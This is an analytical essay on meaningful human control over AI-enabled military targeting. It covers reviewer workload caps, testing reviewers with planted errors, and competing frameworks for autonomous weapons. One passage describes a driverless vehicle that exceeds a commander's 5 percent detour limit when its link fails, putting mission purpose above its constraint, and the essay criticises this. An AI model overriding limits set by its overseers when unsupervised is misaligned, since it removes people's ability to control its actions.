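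The main drawback is the sensor time required. If a drone needs six minutes to reach a site and photograph it, one drone can check ten targets an hour, so thirty proposals an hour would require three drones. A commander short of drones would have to accept fewer strikes or apply the rule only to the riskiest ones. Amoroso and colleagues recommend something close to the second option. They want designers to slow the process down where the stakes are high, and to have the system flag situations in which people are likely to rely on it too much.

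### Workload limits and more than two buttons

A cap on the number of targets each reviewer receives per hour would protect the time these checks need. At six an hour, each reviewer would have an average of ten minutes per target, and a staff of 20 could handle 120 targets an hour. A commander who wanted 300 an hour would need 30 more reviewers. The cap should count every proposal a reviewer receives, because a cap on approvals alone would still let a unit rush its reviewers through hundreds of rejections.

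A cap also needs a rule for the proposals that exceed it. If they wait in a queue, operators will again feel pressure to hurry. Letting them expire without a strike would be safer, though whoever ranks the proposals would then decide which ones operators never review.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that when there is less time than a competent reviewer needs, the machine should act within preset limits instead of sending the action to an approval queue. This makes sense for C-RAM firing at a mortar shell, but not for striking a building or a parked truck, where the time pressure is usually artificial.

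Giving the operator more powers would change the go/no-go role most. Amoroso and colleagues describe decision-support systems as letting people accept, revise or reject the software's suggestions. An operator with a go/no-go screen cannot revise them. With a button to postpone the strike and another to call the surveillance drone back, the operator at the warehouse could have discovered the pipe, as the supervisor did.

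Some launchers will drive away if the operator postpones, and an anxious operator may postpone everything. Two operators may also want the same drone, so somebody has to decide who gets it. When a postponement runs out, the system should treat it as a refusal. If it attacked instead, a go/no-go operator who asked for more time would become a supervisor with a veto window.

Operators also need help with dangers that build up across many strikes. Annett and Giordano propose a command model called SYNTHComm, with mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, transparent outputs and decision logs that others can audit. In the example of the twelve radars, the software could have stopped proposing radars after the third strike until a senior commander agreed to continue. This safeguard would have worked even if the six operators did not know about each other. Annett and Giordano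 present no test of the model. A checkpoint also works only if somebody has guessed the opponent's threshold roughly right.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A military can measure whether such changes make reviewers better at their job. The easiest measures are the time spent on each case and the share of proposals rejected, because the software can record both automatically. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* would compare the time spent with the time available, and the share rejected with the machine's measured error rate, because a reviewer who never rejects a proposal from a machine known to make mistakes is not really reviewing.

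A high rejection rate can also be misleading, since even random rejections can produce one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends that someone review individual cases as well.

Planting proposals known to be wrong is a better test. Airports have done something similar for years. Their X-ray machines add pictures of guns, knives and bombs to images of real luggage, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags, and record whether the screener notices. The screener learns at once if the threat was fake, then examines the bag again without it. The practice also trains screeners, because people tend to miss things they rarely see, and the added pictures mean they see weapons more often.

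Suppose a unit mixes 20 wrong proposals into a reviewer's normal work, and the reviewer rejects six. The measured catch rate is 30 percent, but with so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 54 percent. If the software made 100 real mistakes, this reviewer might let through from 46 to 88 of them.

The result does rule out some catch rates, such as 80 percent, because a reviewer that good would almost never score as low as six. But a reviewer whose true rate was 20 percent would score six or more about a fifth of the time, and one whose true rate was 50 percent would score six or fewer about 6 percent of the time. The test also doesn't show that a colleague who caught ten of the 20 errors is better, because two equally good reviewers would differ by four or more about a quarter of the time by chance.

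Airport screening data give a rough guide to how many planted errors would be enough to score an operator reliably. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, if the threats were hard enough. They cite 0.7 as sufficient for a first impression, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person.

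They also found that a standard formula describes how reliability changes with the length of the test. If *r* is the reliability of the original test and the new one is *k* times as long, then:

new reliability = *kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

For a test with 20 errors instead of 100, *k* is 0.2 and the reliability falls to about 0.32. The table applies the formula to three test lengths, assuming for illustration that targeting reviewers differ from one another about as much as those screeners did.

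| Planted errors | Caught | Plausible range for the true catch rate | Reliability for comparing reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 12–54% | 0.32 |
| 100 | 30 | 21–40% | 0.70 |
| 400 | 120 | 26–35% | 0.90 |

The airport put fictional threats into 2.9 percent of bags. At that rate, a reviewer would see 100 planted errors only after about 3,450 proposals. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 115 hours, or nearly three working weeks. A unit could test itself faster by pooling its reviewers' results. Results from twenty reviewers, each shown 20 planted errors, would give a good estimate of the team's average skill, but not of any one person's.

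The unit must also count how often reviewers reject correct proposals. Suppose the reviewer who caught six of the 20 errors also saw 80 correct proposals. If they rejected four of these, they could distinguish correct proposals from errors to some extent. If they rejected 24, their review was no better than chance, because they rejected 30 percent of the correct proposals and 30 percent of the errors.

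Examining the errors that reviewers miss can help a commander decide what to fix. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as a signal detection task, and one precondition for oversight is that the person can notice the relevant clue. If reviewers missed 14 errors and ten of them left no trace on the screen, for example because the only image was taken before a school was built, the unit needs better data. If the clue was visible in all 14 cases, the unit should look first at time, training and workload.

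Planted errors have to resemble real ones. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners considered about a third of the projected images unrealistic. Even so, in their own study, screeners' scores on projected images predicted who would find real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time AI saves in office work, warns that planted defects can make detection look better than it is. A targeting unit that planted only obvious errors, such as civilian buses, would overestimate how well its operators catch mistakes. Outdated database entries are harder to fake convincingly, and Minab suggests that they matter more.

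The airport method also carries a risk in targeting that is absent at a checkpoint. If a reviewer approves a planted target, the system must stop the order before it reaches a weapon. If that step fails, the weapon could destroy a place that the testers chose because it was harmless. Testing in exercises avoids this risk, but people who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than usual.

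### The case for deciding earlier

Even a reviewer who does well on such a test acts near the end of a long process. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that control extends over time and includes what several people do before and during an operation. Trabucco divides it into three stages: designing the system, planning the operation, and engaging the target.

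Trabucco's opening scenario shows why the earlier stages matter. An armed drone asks permission to strike a vehicle that will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. While the operator is still thinking, the drone fires on its own and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco asks about the people who designed the drone and the planner who allowed it to strike by itself in remote areas. The scenario also supports the last-moment check, because the six would not have died if the designers had made the drone treat silence as a refusal.

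Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in another essay for the Modern War Institute, arguing that last-moment approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest. Santoro imagines soldiers who have heard of a threat involving a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so the soldiers judge each one by how it moves, when it appears and what is nearby. Any way of deciding will miss some threats and hit some innocent people, and reducing one error increases the other. Santoro thinks commanders and political leaders should settle that balance in advance instead of leaving it to a tired operator on duty.

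Santoro disputes the usual objection that war is too unpredictable for rules made in advance, arguing that if a situation is too new for a model trained on a great deal of operational data, one person under stress is unlikely to handle it better. And if the clues that guide a good soldier are systematic, engineers can in principle build them into the model.

During the operation, people would still watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in the pattern of strikes, and step in if they found any. Santoro would hold designers, buyers and commanders responsible in proportion to their fault, as military law already does when it separates honest mistakes from negligence.

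Santoro is right that the balance between the two errors is a policy decision, as the choice of a threshold for proposals shows. But the argument against last-moment approval depends mostly on the operator having "no more information than the system itself possesses". A soldier who can see children climbing out of the van has information the model may lack, and does not need to be better than the model at interpreting white vans to use it.

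Monitoring for systematic failure is also slow. Suppose a fault raises the share of wrong strikes from 2 to 6 percent in a campaign of 100 strikes a day, and assessing the damage takes three days. The unit would hit about 18 wrong targets before the first day's results came in. Watching for unusual patterns would be quicker, but as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, a monitor then needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. The school in Minab would probably not have shown up as a pattern, because it was one wrong entry on a long list. A limit on the age of imagery, set at the design stage, would have been more likely to stop that strike.

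### Weapons that run unsupervised inside preset limits

A weapon with good limits might not need a supervisor. Wood (2026) defends this view in the philosophical paper *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, arguing that a commander can control a weapon through decisions made before launch, even if nobody can guide or stop it once it is in use.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander would keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night when the farmers are at home. The commander could also limit its range, set it to switch off after an hour, require several sensors to agree before it fires, and load a list of markings it must never attack. Each limit narrows what the weapon might do. If the commander wants every armoured vehicle in one square of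 the map destroyed and the weapon does that, Wood thinks it has carried out the commander's will.

A soldier who throws a grenade into a building also cannot call it back or be sure that no civilian is inside, yet people still consider the soldier to be in control of it. Wood adds that defining control as overseeing each attack as it happens would rule out anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and many missile defences. In Wood's view, campaigners who use that definition are proposing a ban without saying so.

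Wood then reverses the usual ranking, arguing that a weapon with preset limits can extend a person's will because the person had to think through the whole attack beforehand. Software that recommends targets often has the opposite effect, because people get involved only after the machine has framed the choice. If they simply defer to it, they have "offloaded" their will, even though they approve every strike. On this view, the go/no-go operator at the warehouse had less control than a commander who launched a well-prepared weapon and did not supervise it afterward.

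This is a fair criticism of the go/no-go role, but the contrast depends on how people behave, not on the kind of machine they use. A lazy commander can launch a weapon with its factory settings, and a careful one can set a decision-support system's thresholds as thoughtfully as Wood's commander sets a map square. Wood accepts that design and training can improve recommendation software, and calls the distinction a first look.

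Wood's standard for control is also weak. According to the paper, someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the weapon and is merely using it with gross negligence. Elsewhere Wood requires users to be competent enough to foresee roughly what a weapon will do, which is closer to what most people mean by control. But if the blind shooter has meaningful control, meeting the standard does little to show whether anyone was the real author of a particular death.

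Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith, excludes systems that keep learning in the field, and does not claim that militaries should use unsupervised weapons.

### Commanding a machine like a subordinate

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing fixed limits with a commander's intent. The proposal draws on mission command, a Prussian tradition that many Western armies have adopted. The commander explains a mission's purpose, the result wanted and the acceptable risks, and leaves the method to subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat capable machines in a similar way. They argue that constant human control conflicts with autonomy and requires a radio link that an enemy can jam.

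In their example, a driverless vehicle has to take a badly wounded soldier to surgery and offers the commander three routes. The commander chooses the one that balances speed and cover, and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, the message fails, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour afterwards, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

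The commander in this story has much more influence than an operator who can only approve or reject. They choose between real alternatives, see the downsides of each, and set the conditions under which the machine must return the decision to them. A targeting system could let its operator do all of this.

The detour is more worrying. Hepworth and colleagues present it as disciplined initiative, a quality armies value in junior officers. But the vehicle exceeded its limit just when nobody could stop it, because its software gave the mission's purpose priority over that limit. Wood's commander, by contrast, has limits that hold when the radio fails. Exceeding a limit does little harm when it only makes a drive slightly longer. But if an armed drone lost its link and stretched its search area by 7 percent to find a launcher, later approval would not help anyone it had killed by mistake.

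### Strict control unless states agree otherwise

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, accept that one level of control cannot suit every weapon, but they would make the strict levels the default. They want humans to prevent failures from harming civilians, bear responsibility under criminal law, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. Under this default, a human must either select the target or choose among targets that a program suggests, unless states have agreed on an exception. It would not be enough for the human to approve a single proposed target or to have only a veto.

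Exceptions would take the form of if-then rules. Each would specify what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and then the least control that is acceptable:

| Weapon and use | Least control allowed |
|---|---|
| Purely defensive, against objects such as incoming shells | A human supervises and can veto |
| Attack on a target that people chose during planning | A human approves after confirming that nothing relevant has changed |
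| Attack on people where no civilians are present, as on the high seas or in a desert | A human approves and can spare anyone who is wounded or surrendering |
| Anything without an agreed exception | A human selects the target or chooses among several |

Weapons that loiter, learn or work in swarms would normally need the stricter levels, because their behaviour is harder to predict. Under the exception for defensive weapons, Phalanx and similar guns could keep working as they do now, which answers much of Wood's complaint about a disguised ban.

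The warehouse strike would not qualify for any of the exceptions. Software had just found the truck, which stood at the edge of a town, so a yes-or-no approval would not meet the standard. The strike in Minab could have qualified for approval because planners had chosen the target long before. But that exception assumes the planners chose correctly, and the final check covers only what has changed since then. An approver would have needed a new picture and some reason to compare it with the old one.

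Amoroso and Tamburrini's main objection to preset limits is that the scene may change after launch. Israel's Harpy drone can circle over an area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars to attack. A radar that was in an empty field at launch may be beside a hospital by the time the drone finds it. If there is a 2 percent chance in any hour that civilians come near the target, the chance is about 0.5 percent over 15 minutes but 17 percent over nine hours. Wood's comparison to a grenade, which explodes within seconds, therefore holds much better for short missions than for long ones.

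Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter than Wood even about short missions. The British Brimstone missile, which uses the same kind of radar as Wood's imagined anti-tank weapon, can search for targets inside a box its operator has drawn on a map. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider it a borderline case but would not exempt it, because the missile picks the target. They point out that an early version of Brimstone, which could only work this way, did not meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person choose the target with a laser.

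In principle, the two sides are closer than this suggests. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept preset limits if the area and time were so tightly restricted that each targeting decision could be traced reliably to a human. Wood says in a footnote that responsible use will demand narrow limits on both. They mostly disagree about who should decide how narrow the limits must be. Wood leaves this to competent commanders, while Amoroso and Tamburrini want governments to agree on it before anyone uses the weapon.

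The strict default is safer for civilians if states adopt it, but that is unlikely to happen soon because the talks in Geneva are slow. An army that waits for permission may also face an enemy that doesn't wait. The default doesn't avoid the triage trap either, because a human who chooses among several targets still sees only those the software has suggested.
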